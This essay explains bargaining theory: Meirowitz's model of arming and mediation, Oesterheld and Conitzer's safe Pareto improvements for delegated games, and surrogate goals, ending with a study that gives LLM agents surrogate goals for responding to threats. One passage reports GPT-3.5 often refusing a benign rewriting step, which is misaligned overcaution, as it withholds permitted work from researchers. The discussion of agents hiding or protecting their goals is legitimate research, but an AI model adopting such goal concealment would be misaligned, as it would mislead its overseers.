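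Evidence from real disputes mostly fits the laboratory results, though it is harder to interpret because the industries that use arbitration may differ from the rest. Bolton and Katok cite research on strikes in American manufacturing, which found fewer strikes where strikes cost more. In the Canadian public sector, disputes are more common under compulsory arbitration than under a right to strike, but Currie and McConnell (1991), in *Collective Bargaining in the Public Sector*, found that the disputes cost less in total. Wages were also higher under arbitration. So a procedure can save money overall and still leave employers worse off, because it also changes how the two sides divide the money.

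### Peace talks and arming

The prospect of an easier settlement can affect how governments prepare for a dispute, long before they negotiate. Meirowitz and colleagues study a model in which two countries each decide in secret whether to pay for a strong army. Each country then demands a share of a disputed prize, and incompatible demands lead to war. War destroys part of the prize, and a strong army usually beats a weak one.

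In an example of their model, the prize is worth $100, and war reduces it to $80. Equally matched countries each expect $40 from fighting. A strong country beats a weak one 90 percent of the time, so it expects $72 and its opponent $8. A strong army costs $16.

In the best equilibrium without talks, each country arms with probability 0.6. A strong country demands $72, and a weak one asks for $28 to avoid a fight. Two weak countries share the prize equally. Two strong ones go to war, so the chance of war is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. On average, each country ends up with $36.80 after paying for its army.

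Now suppose the countries meet before they make their demands. They tell each other how strong they are, and some pairs of strong countries agree on an equal split. War would become rarer if countries armed as often as before, but they arm more often because the talks reduce the risk of fighting another strong country, which is what deters arming. In this example, a country is indifferent about arming only if a strong country faces a 60 percent chance of war. If talks settle a tenth of the disputes between strong countries, the chance of meeting a strong opponent has to rise to 2/3, since 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6. War then occurs with probability 2/3 × 0.6, or 40 percent.

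Meirowitz and colleagues prove that peace talks can lead countries to arm more, fight more and end up worse off than they would without them. This happens whenever talks make a peaceful settlement more likely at every given level of arming, as long as arming is neither too cheap nor too expensive and a strong army has a large enough advantage.

A mediator can avoid this. She asks each country in private how strong it is, then proposes a settlement that does not always reveal the other country's answer. Sometimes she proposes an equal split between a strong country and a weak one, so a strong country offered an equal split can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. She chooses how often she does this so that the strong country is just willing to accept. When both countries say they are strong, she usually lets them fight, because otherwise weak countries would claim to be strong.

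| | Chance that each country arms | Chance of war | Each country expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 60% | 36% | $36.80 |
| Talks that settle a tenth of disputes between strong countries | 67% | 40% | $35.30 |
| Mediation | 55% | 27% | $38.50 |

Direct talks make being strong more attractive, because a strong country can hope to avoid a war with another strong one. With the mediator, a strong country expects exactly what it would get by fighting, and the benefits of peace go to the weak. Countries therefore have less reason to arm, even though the mediator arrives after they have decided whether to arm and tries only to settle the current dispute.

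The mediator needs no army, money or secret intelligence, but she must be willing to walk away. If she would always try again, a weak country could safely exaggerate its strength. Meirowitz and colleagues argue that experienced mediators understand this. They also argue that their model's results hold even if there is a modest chance that the countries negotiate again after she leaves. The model also assumes that armies are at least partly secret. In the Demand Game, both countries always arm and have nothing to tell a mediator in confidence, so her method would not help Alice and Bob.

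### Separating the harm from the incentive

In the Demand Game, war harms the countries when they fight, and the prospect of that harm makes their commissions willing to yield. The treaty against bombing reduces both the harm and the willingness to yield.

Suppose the parliaments could reduce only the harm. Let a double demand pay each country h, while the commissions go on acting as if it paid −3. In the mixed equilibrium, each commission still demands with probability 1/4, and each country expects

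1 − (1 − h)/16.

This is 0.75 when h is −3, 0.875 when h is −1, and 1 when h is 1. Every reduction in harm now helps both countries, including the partial reductions that made them worse off when the commissions experienced the lower harm.

Commissions that act on the same payoffs as before have the same reasons to demand or yield, so the benefit does not depend on the mixed equilibrium.

Keeping the commissions afraid would not be enough. If they treated a double demand as if its payoff were −9, they would rarely clash in the mixed equilibrium. But a commission that would have demanded the desert and won it might hold back, and its country would get 1 instead of 2. Final-offer arbitration had a similar drawback in Kritikos's experiment, where it kept disputes rare but changed how much each side got.

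The parliaments therefore need to lower the harm to their countries while leaving the commissions' incentives unchanged. They can't keep the milder outcome secret, because Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that both commissions see the instructions. The commissions have to avoid a clash as they would avoid a war, even though they know it would be harmless to their countries. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the parliaments could achieve this by paying each commission according to the altered payoffs. A parliament that felt safer could still appoint a bolder commission.

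## The safe Pareto improvement on the Demand Game

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's arrangement, a clash has different payoffs for the countries than for their commissions. The parliaments jointly order each commission to choose only between DL and RL, so neither country raises an army. They also order each commission to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were a war. To ensure this, the parliaments can pay the commissions according to the left half of the table below. The right half shows the countries' payoffs, which are the same as in the unarmed quarter of the Demand Game.

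| | Commissions' payoffs: Bobbesia DL | Commissions' payoffs: Bobbesia RL | Countries' payoffs: Bobbesia DL | Countries' payoffs: Bobbesia RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland DL** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland RL** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The two halves differ only in the cell where both leaders claim the desert. There, each commission gets the reward for a war, but each country gets 1.

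The left half contains the same numbers as the reduced Demand Game, with DL in place of DM and RL in place of RM. Alice therefore faces the same choice she would have faced with an army.

Neither order would be enough alone. A ban on armies alone would fix the split in advance at 1 each. If the parliaments only changed the reward for a clash of leaders, both commissions would still arm and risk a real war, because an armed country gets 5 from an unarmed neighbour.

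The parliaments can avoid charging their commissions for a clash by rescaling the payoffs, since rescaling a player's payoffs leaves the game isomorphic. Aliceland could pay its commission $40,000 plus $10,000 per point, which comes to $60,000 for winning the desert, $50,000 if neither side claims it, $40,000 for yielding and $10,000 for a clash. Bobbesia could use a different scale. This works as long as each commission values every extra dollar equally.

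### What makes an improvement safe

Let G be the original game and Π(G) the outcome that the representatives would reach in it. The principals don't know what Π(G) is, so Oesterheld and Conitzer treat it as a random variable, though nobody has to know its probabilities. A *subset game* S keeps some or all of the actions in G and may give the representatives new payoffs. Let u stand for the principals' own payoffs. Then S is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on G if, for every principal,

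u(Π(S)) ≥ u(Π(G)) with certainty.

The SPI is strict if at least one principal also has a positive probability of doing better.

Since u measures only what the principals care about, the −3 in the commissions' contracts does not count against the arrangement. The comparison is also stricter than comparing averages. Suppose a new arrangement avoided war but gave the desert to Bobbesia whenever Aliceland would have won it, and to Aliceland whenever Bobbesia would have won it. Both countries would gain on average in the mixed equilibrium. But Aliceland would sometimes get 0 where it would have got 2, so the arrangement is not an SPI.

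Later papers define safe Pareto improvements differently. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* allows any change to the two sides' programs that leaves both at least as well off, whatever programs they started with. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper uses a narrower definition. They remove the irrational actions from the original game and the new one, then check that the remaining games are isomorphic and that the new one is at least as good in every outcome and better in some. Anyone with the payoff tables can check this, but it is a guarantee only if the representatives play isomorphic games the same way.

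### Two assumptions about the commissions

The original definition compares two games, but the commissions will play only one of them. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore need assumptions about how play in one game relates to play in another, and they make two.

The *removal assumption* is that representatives never play a strictly dominated action and that deleting such an action from the game doesn't change what they do. The second part assumes more than ordinary rationality. It implies, for instance, that Alice isn't more likely to play DM just because it beats many bad alternatives.

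The *isomorphism assumption* is that representatives play two isomorphic games the same way if neither game has strictly dominated actions. For example, if both representatives would demand in one game, both would take the corresponding action in the other.

Some games match each other in several ways, and then the assumption is only that one of the matchings holds. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, for example, replacing rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock gives the same game again. If the assumption covered every matching, a player who chose rock would also have to choose paper in the same game. In the Demand Game, only one matching is possible, because the four outcomes of the reduced game give Aliceland four different payoffs and a matching has to keep them in order.

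Neither assumption specifies what the commissions will do. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with an imaginary book, which also shows that the assumptions are consistent. Each page describes a game without dominated actions and gives one recommended action. Every game without dominated actions is isomorphic to the game on exactly one page. To play any game, a commission removes the dominated actions, finds the matching page and follows its recommendation.

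Alice and Bob own books that cover the same games but may give different advice. Each of them would turn to the same page for the reduced Demand Game and the unarmed game. If the advice in both books is to demand, the commissions would go to war in the first game and send both leaders in the second. If only Alice's book advises demanding, Aliceland wins the desert in both games.

The books always recommend a definite action. If a player might want to randomise, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that the random choice was made before the book was printed. A commission that randomises separately for each game satisfies the assumptions only in a weaker sense. It demands with the same probability in both games, but Aliceland might win in one and lose in the other. The guarantee then no longer holds for each country's actual payoff, but its expected payoff still cannot fall, which would probably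 satisfy most parliaments.

### The proof

The proof links the two games through *outcome correspondences*. A correspondence assigns to each outcome of one game a set of possible outcomes of another. It holds if, whatever outcome the commissions reach in the first game, their play of the second is certain to end in the set assigned to that outcome. An outcome whose set is empty then never occurs.

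The proof for the Demand Game has four steps:

1. DL and RL are strictly dominated for both countries. By the removal assumption, we can delete them one at a time. Each of the four armed outcomes corresponds to itself, and the other twelve correspond to nothing.
2. The reduced game is isomorphic to the game that the parliaments have given their commissions. By the isomorphism assumption, DM corresponds to DL and RM corresponds to RL.
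3. Correspondences can be chained. If an outcome of the first game leads to one in the second, and that leads to one in the third, then the first leads to the third. This links the original Demand Game to the unarmed game.
4. We compare the countries' own payoffs along the chain.

| Default play | Play under the arrangement | Countries' payoffs by default | Countries' payoffs under the arrangement |
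|---|---|---|---|
| DM, DM | DL, DL | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| DM, RM | DL, RL | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| RM, DM | RL, DL | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| RM, RM | RL, RL | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

No payoff falls in any row, so the arrangement is an SPI. The improvement is strict if default play has any chance of ending in war. If the commissions were certain to reach one of the two pure equilibria, the arrangement would only change who carries the claim to the desert.

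Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that an SPI always comes with a correspondence of this kind, in which no outcome leads to a worse one for any principal. So claiming that an arrangement is safe also means claiming something about how play in the two games is related. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, they show that with only the two assumptions above, chaining correspondences repeatedly will eventually reveal every safe improvement that the assumptions imply. With arbitrary further assumptions about which outcomes go together, this method can miss some.

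In the mixed equilibrium, each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1, because the 1/16 chance of a clash no longer does any harm. Each commission still expects 0.75 under its own contract, so its reasons to demand or yield are the same. Under the dollar contract, it would expect $47,500 in either game.

### Why each order depends on the other

Suppose Aliceland ordered its commission to stay unarmed whatever Bobbesia did. Bobbesia could then order its own commission to arm. It would invade and get 5, leaving Aliceland with −5. Each parliament must therefore make its order conditional on the other's.

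Oesterheld and Conitzer describe one way to do this, using the kind of instruction that produces cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both parliaments submit the same program: "If the opponent's program is equal to this one, play the unarmed game; otherwise play DM." The command to play the unarmed game leaves the choice between DL and RL to the commission, so the parliament doesn't have to know how to choose.

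This is an equilibrium because Bobbesia can't gain by deviating. If it submits anything else, Alice plays DM, and Bobbesia gets at most 0, by playing RM. If it submits the same program as Aliceland, it gets 0, 1 or 2, depending on how the commissions play the unarmed game.

In the general theorem, every SPI is an equilibrium of this kind if default play also gives each player, on average, at least the payoff the other players could hold them down to, which is 0 in the Demand Game. A country that expected frequent wars might value default play at less than 0, but the arrangement would still be an equilibrium for it because none of the unarmed outcomes gives it less than 0.

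These programs are easy to break by accident. If one parliament adds a comma to its copy, the two texts differ, both commissions play DM, and war is certain. The programs could compare behaviour instead of text, as in "stay unarmed if the other program would stay unarmed against this one", but each would then have to run the other, which would have to run the first, and neither would finish. Researchers have found ways around this, including programs that look for a proof of how the other will act. For two parliaments, the simplest solution is probably a joint contract that takes effect only once both have signed.

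Besides protecting Aliceland, the order to play DM makes the program a threat as well as an offer. If Bobbesia ignores the offer and gives its commission the usual loose instruction, Bob can see that Alice is bound to demand the desert, so he yields and Aliceland gets 2. Under a gentler version, Alice would play the original game as well as she can if Bobbesia didn't join. But then Bobbesia could bind its own commission to DM, and Alice, seeing this, would do best to yield.

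The philosopher and economist Amartya Sen and the sociologist Werner Raub earlier proposed changing representatives' preferences for a different purpose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players give their representatives a preference for matching the other's choice, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this changes what the representatives do, starting from a default that everyone can predict. The parliaments cannot predict what their commissions will do, so they use new preferences to keep that behaviour the same.

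### Where the removal assumption runs out

The removal assumption is standard in game theory, at least for commissions that play once and cannot make further commitments. But it applies only to strict dominance, and a trivial change to the Demand Game can make it inapplicable.

Suppose Aliceland's army can also reach the desert by a second road, which adds an action, DM′. This action gives the same payoffs as DM if Bobbesia is armed, but if Bobbesia is unarmed, the second road is slower and an invasion gives Aliceland 4 instead of 5. DM does not strictly dominate DM′, because they tie whenever Bobbesia is armed. The reduced game therefore has three actions for Aliceland, while the unarmed game has only two, so the games are not isomorphic. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that their two assumptions then yield no useful SPI.

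The second road hardly makes the arrangement more dangerous, so the gap is in the proof. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest closing it by also assuming that deleting one of two actions with identical payoffs makes no strategic difference. After the usual removals, DM and DM′ have identical payoffs, so we can delete either. The resulting correspondence maps both to DL. Unlike a dominated action, a duplicate may still be played in the default game, so it needs a counterpart in the new game.

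A tempting alternative is to remove weakly dominated actions too. These are actions that are never better than some alternative and are sometimes worse. DM′ would then disappear immediately. But the order of removal can affect the result, as in this standard example with Ana and Ben:

| | Ben: left | Ben: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana: middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Ana: bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

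Middle weakly dominates both top and bottom. If we remove top first, right weakly dominates left for Ben, so we conclude that he plays right. If we remove bottom first, left weakly dominates right, so we conclude that he plays left. An assumption that allowed both removals would therefore be contradictory, because it would imply both that Ben certainly plays right and that he certainly plays left.

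With strict dominance, the order in which we remove actions never matters, even if we also remove actions that are strictly worse than some random mixture of others. Sauerberg and Oesterheld allow any method of removal that removes nothing more when applied a second time and that treats isomorphic games alike.

### Names that carry meaning

The argument depends mostly on the isomorphism assumption. The Demand Game uses a mild form of it, because the commissions' payoffs are the same in both games and only the action names differ. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's later examples, two versions of Chicken are isomorphic because every payoff x in one becomes 2x + 4 in the other. Expecting the same play in both versions also requires us to believe that doubling the stakes makes no difference.

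But the names of the actions can matter, because players often coordinate on a focal point, and the names may affect which outcome stands out. Suppose Aliceland is famous for its army and Bobbesia for its eloquent president. With armies, both commissions expect Aliceland to demand the desert, so Aliceland gets 2 and Bobbesia gets 0. With leaders, both expect Bobbesia's president to go, and the payoffs are reversed. The two tables contain the same numbers, and the commissions reach an equilibrium in both. But Aliceland loses the desert by the switch to leaders, which prevents no war because there would have been none with armies.

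Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that relevant context should count as part of the game. This keeps the assumption but narrows it, since it would no longer apply to games with different contexts unless the principals found a way to carry the context over along with the actions. In a real dispute, armies and presidents will rarely have the same associations, so the parliaments would have to work to make the new choice resemble the old one. They could, for example, have the same officials fill in the same forms, and change only what happens after both forms are marked "demand".

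### Commissions that know the war is not real

Alice knows that a clash of leaders will not hurt Aliceland. If she cares only about her fee, this makes no difference to her, because the contract pays her as if there had been a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives have no conflicting interests of their own, but a loyal representative may care about her country as well as her fee.

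Suppose Alice gives weight w to her contract and 1 − w to Aliceland's real payoff. The two agree everywhere except in a clash, which is now worth

−3w + 1 × (1 − w) = 1 − 4w

to her. If w is 1, this is −3, as the parliaments intended. If w is 1/2, it is −1, and she demands the desert whenever she thinks Bob is less than 50 percent likely to do so. If w is below 1/4, a clash is worth more to her than yielding, so she always demands.

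If Bob cares only about his fee and knows this about Alice, he yields every time. Aliceland gets 2 and Bobbesia gets 0, even if Bobbesia would have won the desert by default. Bobbesia loses out because its commission keeps to the contract and Aliceland's does not. The arrangement works best with representatives who don't care what happens to their countries.

As long as the ban on armies holds, no failure of this kind can bring back the war. If we measure both countries' payoffs in the same unit, every unarmed outcome gives them a total of 2, so commissions that play the new game differently can only change how that total is split. The arrangement is then no longer safe for each country, but it still removes the conflict.

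### When everyone expects the arrangement

A broader objection is that the framing is unrealistic. The two assumptions compare how given commissions would play two games, but don't establish that the parliaments would appoint the same commissions with the arrangement as without it. The guarantee holds only if everyone behaves outside the game as if nobody had ever thought of SPIs. That is plausible when the offer comes as a surprise, as with the sealed envelopes, but much less plausible once such arrangements are common.

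The commissions can become bolder even if nobody intends it. Suppose many pairs of countries use the arrangement, and parliaments reappoint the commissions that win the highest payoffs. A commission that always demands gets its country 1 against another that demands and 2 against one that yields. A commission that always yields gets 0 against one that demands and 1 against one that yields. Always demanding does better against either opponent, so commissions that do it replace the rest over time. With real armies, always demanding would do worse than always yielding once more than a quarter of opponents also demanded.

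Once every commission demands, the countries that would have received a payoff above 1 by default are worse off. Hard-line commissions also make a real war more likely whenever they meet a country that has not signed.

The objection is weaker for an isolated dispute. Two parliaments could hire their usual commissions and promise to pay them only according to the table. Aliceland's parliament might still urge Alice never to yield, but she would lose money by listening. The parliament could look for a bolder commission instead, though it may be hard to tell in advance how bold a negotiator will be. But people may be better at choosing aggressive negotiators than they realise, and if they choose by results, they don't need to know that they are selecting for aggression.

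It also matters when the goals change. An agent that changes its own goals immediately will make all its later decisions with the new goals, including how boldly to bargain. A person who plans to hand over to an agent with the new goals in twenty years can keep making choices with the old goals until then. For example, they might train the agent to be more aggressive because they expect its conflicts to be harmless.

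Part of the disagreement is about what the representatives are committing to. Alice could promise to respond to Bobbesia's leader exactly as she would respond to its army. That is fairly easy to check, but she could keep the promise by refusing to yield to either. A stronger promise would be to respond as she would have if armies had been the only option. This rules out the extra boldness, but if such arrangements have been normal for decades, it may be unclear what Aliceland's commission would have been like without them.

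The Center on Long-Term Risk compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It has proposed two versions of the requirement that demands stay the same. *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the SPI. *Foreknowledge independence* requires an agent to make the demands it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that the other side would not take part.

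An agent can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. Suppose Aliceland expects Bobbesia to sign and appoints a commission that always demands the desert, whether or not Bobbesia signs. This satisfies participation independence. But Aliceland would have appointed a more cautious commission if it had known from the start that Bobbesia would refuse, so its demands violate foreknowledge independence. If Bobbesia does refuse, the plan for an SPI may help cause a war.

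The Center on Long-Term Risk considers it an open question which requirement the other side would insist on. Foreknowledge independence seems closer to what the Demand Game needs, since its guarantee compares the arrangement with a world in which nobody relied on it. But foreknowledge independence is harder to verify, because Bobbesia would have to know how Aliceland would have chosen its commission under different expectations. The Center is investigating whether an agent could avoid this difficulty by adopting a new goal and delegating fully to a successor that has it. The other side would then only have to check the successor's goals.

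## Surrogate goals: deflecting threats from one side only

The arrangement in the Demand Game needs both parliaments, because a country that disarmed alone would invite an invasion. But a side that faces a threat can sometimes remove the harm by itself. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), a business owner delegates some decisions to an AI agent. A rival threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about the business unless the owner leaves the local market.

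The owner can prepare for this by giving the agent the added goal of preventing the rival from burning money. The agent must treat $100 burned exactly as it treats $100 spent on ads. The rival can then threaten to burn $100 instead, and if it carries out that threat, the owner loses nothing. This kind of added goal is called a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

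### Who gains and who loses

Suppose leaving the market would cost the owner $300 and earn the rival $300, and the ads would cost the owner $1,000 in lost sales. The owner's result comes first in each cell.

| | Rival threatens to run ads | Rival threatens to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent gives in** | −300, 300 | −300, 300 |
| **Agent refuses, rival backs down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent refuses, rival carries out the threat** | −1,000, −100 | 0, −100 |

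Once the agent has refused, carrying out either threat costs the rival $100 and gains it nothing in this dispute. A rival that cared only about this dispute would back down, so the agent could ignore the threat. But Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, points out that a threat becomes credible if the threatener might benefit from carrying it out, for example by gaining a reputation for keeping its word. The target cannot be sure whether the threatener would benefit. It should refuse if it would lose more by giving in than the threatened harm multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Here, the agent should refuse if that chance is below 30 percent.

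If the chance is 20 percent, the agent refuses. The owner then expects to lose $200 if the rival threatened ads, but nothing if the rival threatened to burn money. In the second case, the rival does as well as before.

If the chance is 40 percent, the agent gives in to either threat and the owner loses $300, so the surrogate goal has brought no benefit. The owner may even regret it, since ignoring the threat to burn money would have cost nothing. But if the agent ignored such threats, the rival would go back to threatening ads, so the agent has to make real concessions to protect something its owner doesn't care about.

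A surrogate goal reduces the harm from threats that the rival carries out, but it does not stop extortion. The target may still lose resources to the extortionist, who may become more powerful as a result.

Ordering the agent never to give in would protect the owner's place in the market, but it would leave the rival worse off and the owner exposed to the ads. If the owner instead paid the rival to leave it alone, it would have to estimate how much the rival could otherwise extract. A surrogate goal doesn't require this estimate, because the agent's reactions stay the same.

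It also works only against harm that the rival inflicts to apply pressure. If the ads would win new customers for the rival, the rival would have a reason to run them anyway, and burning money would be a poor substitute.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call a safe Pareto improvement *unilateral* if only one principal gives their representative new instructions. In their example, which doesn't involve a threat, two robots share a resource and must each choose one of two projects. Robot 1 always does better by stealing from the shared supply, so Robot 2 controls access tightly, which slows both of them down. Robot 1's owner can forbid theft and reward the robot for each pair of projects as if the stealing and the tight control had continued. Robot 2 can then allow free access, even though its own instructions haven't changed.

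### Conditions for deflecting a threat

In the original blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Baumann imagines someone who fears death threats and adopts the goal of preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. This person hopes an extortionist will threaten to make the sphere rather than to kill. Baumann sets out several conditions for this to work.

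The new goal must be credible, because an extortionist acts on beliefs about what the target values. If the rival doubts that the agent minds the burning of money, it will threaten to run ads instead. The owner is then no worse off than without the surrogate goal, since the agent still responds to threats against the business. Credibility is hard to establish once the agent has adopted the goal, because the agent then has a reason to hide it, as revealing it invites threats. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it. Advanced AI might make credibility easier to establish if the rival could run an accurate simulation of the agent, or if developers built in the surrogate goal from the start.

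The change should also leave the threatener no worse off. If surrogate threats were less effective than ordinary ones, extortionists would have a reason to punish anyone who adopted such a goal. They would aim the punishment at the original goal, since the target cares only about that goal when deciding whether to adopt a new one. If surrogate threats were more effective, they would attract more extortion. The platinum sphere could have this problem, because death threats are illegal and threats to make a sphere are not.

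Baumann therefore recommends a "threatener-neutral" goal, which makes threats neither more nor less attractive. But a goal may not stay neutral. For instance, better mining could make platinum spheres cheap. Burning money is more stable, because burning $100 always costs $100. It may still not match all the consequences of running ads, which could include a lawsuit or a loss of customers' respect.

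A surrogate goal should not distract the agent when nobody is making threats. An owner would not want an agent to spend money to stop strangers from burning their own. The goal could concern something very rare, like the sphere, or it could apply only when someone makes a threat. The second option requires the agent to tell a threat from an offer of trade, which Baumann considers difficult.

This condition conflicts with credibility. Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people infer what an agent values largely from what it does. If an agent often acts to protect its owner's sales but never acts to prevent money from being burned, an observer will see that it cares about the sales but may conclude that it doesn't care about the burning. The agent could spend some resources on its surrogate goal to prove that it cares, but the owner would lose those resources.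 Letting others inspect the agent's goals would avoid the conflict.

An extortionist who wants to apply as much pressure as possible might threaten both the surrogate goal and the original goal. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal that allows larger threats as the stakes rise, so that the extortionist can threaten to make a larger sphere, or set a larger fire, instead of adding a death threat.

The agent may also want to change its goals again. Once it cares about the sphere, it has a reason to protect this goal with another surrogate, or to drop the goal so that nobody can exploit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection to a similar idea. Baumann thinks the agent could commit to keeping its goals, but he isn't sure how to do this without also preventing useful changes.

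Surrogate goals are harder to use when several people share a goal. If each member of a family adopts a different surrogate, a threat against one surrogate pressures only one person, while a threat to kill a relative pressures them all. The extortionist may then prefer the death threat. The family could avoid this by choosing the same surrogate, but people whose interests only partly overlap would not want threats meant for the others to target them too.

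### When only the threatener knows the costs

To make a surrogate goal neutral, the owner needs to know what each threat would cost the rival. Suppose the rival has unused credit with a newspaper, so $100 worth of ads costs it only $70. Burning $100 would put the same pressure on the agent at a higher cost, so the rival keeps threatening to run ads. The owner doesn't know about the credit, so can't see why the surrogate goal has failed.

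The remedy is to make the agent somewhat more responsive to surrogate threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes this with a cost ratio. If the ratio is 1.5, the agent is as likely to give in to a threat to burn $100 as to an equally credible threat to spend $150 on ads. The rival can then replace a threat to buy $100 worth of ads, which would cost it $70, with a threat to burn about $67. If the rival had to pay the full price for ads, a ratio barely above 1 would be enough to make it prefer the surrogate threat.

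A higher ratio weakens the owner's bargaining position. A rival without newspaper credit can now spend $67 to apply the pressure of $100 worth of ads, so it may make threats more readily or demand more. The arrangement is therefore only approximately a safe Pareto improvement.

The owner could instead make the agent less responsive to threats of ads. But a rival that didn't know about or understand the surrogate goal would still make such threats. The agent would then refuse some demands that it would have done better to accept.

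Baumann models the tradeoff between deflecting threats and losing bargaining power. Let D be the amount by which the surrogate threat is cheaper for the threatener to carry out, which only the threatener knows. The threatener chooses the surrogate whenever D is above zero. If T is the harm from an ordinary threat and p is the chance that the threatener carries it out, the surrogate goal saves the target an average of

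p × T × P(D > 0),

where P(D > 0) is the probability that the surrogate threat is cheaper. Baumann uses the Nash bargaining solution to estimate the cost. A threatener with a cheaper threat has less to lose from disagreement, so it gets a larger concession. The target's average loss is

a × E[max(D, 0)] / 2,

where a measures how credible the threat is, from 0 to 1, and E stands for the average.

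In Baumann's example, the costs of the two threats vary independently around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. The target can choose how much lower the surrogate threat's average cost is. The table applies his formulas to a fully credible threat (a = 1) that has a 10 percent chance of causing 20 units of harm.

| Average cost advantage of the surrogate | Chance that the threatener chooses it | Harm avoided | Bargaining loss | Net gain |
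|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 76% | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 98% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Of these four options, a moderate advantage of 1 is best. To deflect nearly every threat, the target would have to make concessions that outweigh the benefit of deflecting the last few. If the threat would do only 4 units of harm, all four options would leave the target worse off. Surrogate goals are therefore most useful against threats that would be disastrous if carried out.

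The threatener may also know how vulnerable the target's original goal is but only be able to estimate the vulnerability of the surrogate. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) analyzes this case. In one of its examples, the threatener worries about wasting a threat on a target that barely cares, and gains little from finding one that cares a great deal. By Baumann's formula, if the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction, the surrogate has to seem about 1.6 times as vulnerable as the original goal, on average, before the threatener will choose it. With a factor of three, it has to seem 3.3 times as vulnerable.

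A threatener that cared only about average vulnerability would need just a slight advantage. Baumann doesn't know which kind of threatener is more realistic. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* is more optimistic. It leaves out private information for simplicity and expects that including it would not change which measures against AI conflict are most promising.

### Teaching language models to treat burning money as a threat

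Oesterheld, Riché, Filip Sondej, Jesse Clifton and Conitzer tested whether agents based on language models can respond to surrogate threats as they respond to ordinary ones. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then reviewed and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its online directory. Each scenario has three versions:

- an ordinary threat, such as spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant
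- a surrogate threat to burn the amount of money that the ordinary threat would cost
- a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas

The model had to choose between giving in and refusing. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues instructed the models to ignore silly threats and give in to very effective ones, with examples of each. The results show how well a model can carry over its reactions from one kind of threat to another, but not whether those reactions are wise or how the model would behave without these instructions.

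They compared four ways of giving a model the surrogate goal.

With prompting, the model receives an explanation of surrogate goals, an instruction to treat the burning of money like an equally expensive attack on the user, and examples of what counts as a surrogate threat.

*Fine-tuning* continues the training of an existing model on new examples. Oesterheld and colleagues recorded responses to ordinary threats, then trained GPT-3.5 to give the same responses to the matching surrogate threats. They used 69 scenarios for training and kept 32 for testing.

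*Three-step scaffolding.* Scaffolding is ordinary code that calls a model several times. The first call checks whether the text contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the second call rewrites it as an ordinary threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. The third call decides how to respond. Each call starts afresh, so if the first two work perfectly, the third contains no mention of burning money, and the model must respond as it would to the ordinary threat. A model that did all three steps in one conversation might refuse more often, because the conversation would show that the user was in no real danger.

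*Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translator.* This method uses the same three steps, but a version of GPT-3.5 trained on 71 pairs of threats does the rewriting.

### Measuring the difference

For each scenario, Oesterheld and colleagues compared the model's probability of giving in to the ordinary threat before it had a surrogate goal with its probability of giving in to the surrogate threat afterwards. They squared the differences and averaged them over all scenarios. Squaring prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. Otherwise, a model that gave in too often in half of the scenarios and too rarely in the rest might look perfect.

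Oesterheld and colleagues estimated each probability from 20 responses, so the observed rates can differ by chance even when the true probabilities are equal. For example, if a model gives in to both threats exactly half the time, the squared difference between the observed rates will average 0.025, which corresponds to a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting an estimate of the random variation. The corrected figure is right on average, but it can fall below zero when the two rates are very close. A true value of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of roughly 3 percentage points.

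By this measure, fine-tuning worked best, three-step scaffolding was close behind, and simple prompting was much worse. The ranking was the same across the models tested. But GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, so its scaffolding results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own earlier responses also worked better than fine-tuning it on those of GPT-4, a stronger model.

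### Side effects

A surrogate goal should change only how the agent responds to surrogate threats. Fine-tuning and scaffolding left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while simple prompting altered them considerably. Fine-tuned and scaffolded models generally did not become more likely to give in to pointless threats, while the effect of simple prompting varied by model.

Oesterheld and colleagues wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which the agent could prevent money from burning but nobody was using the burning as a threat. Some were deliberately confusing, such as one where a bush fire "threatens" a house full of cash. The table gives the approximate change in how often models acted to save the money.

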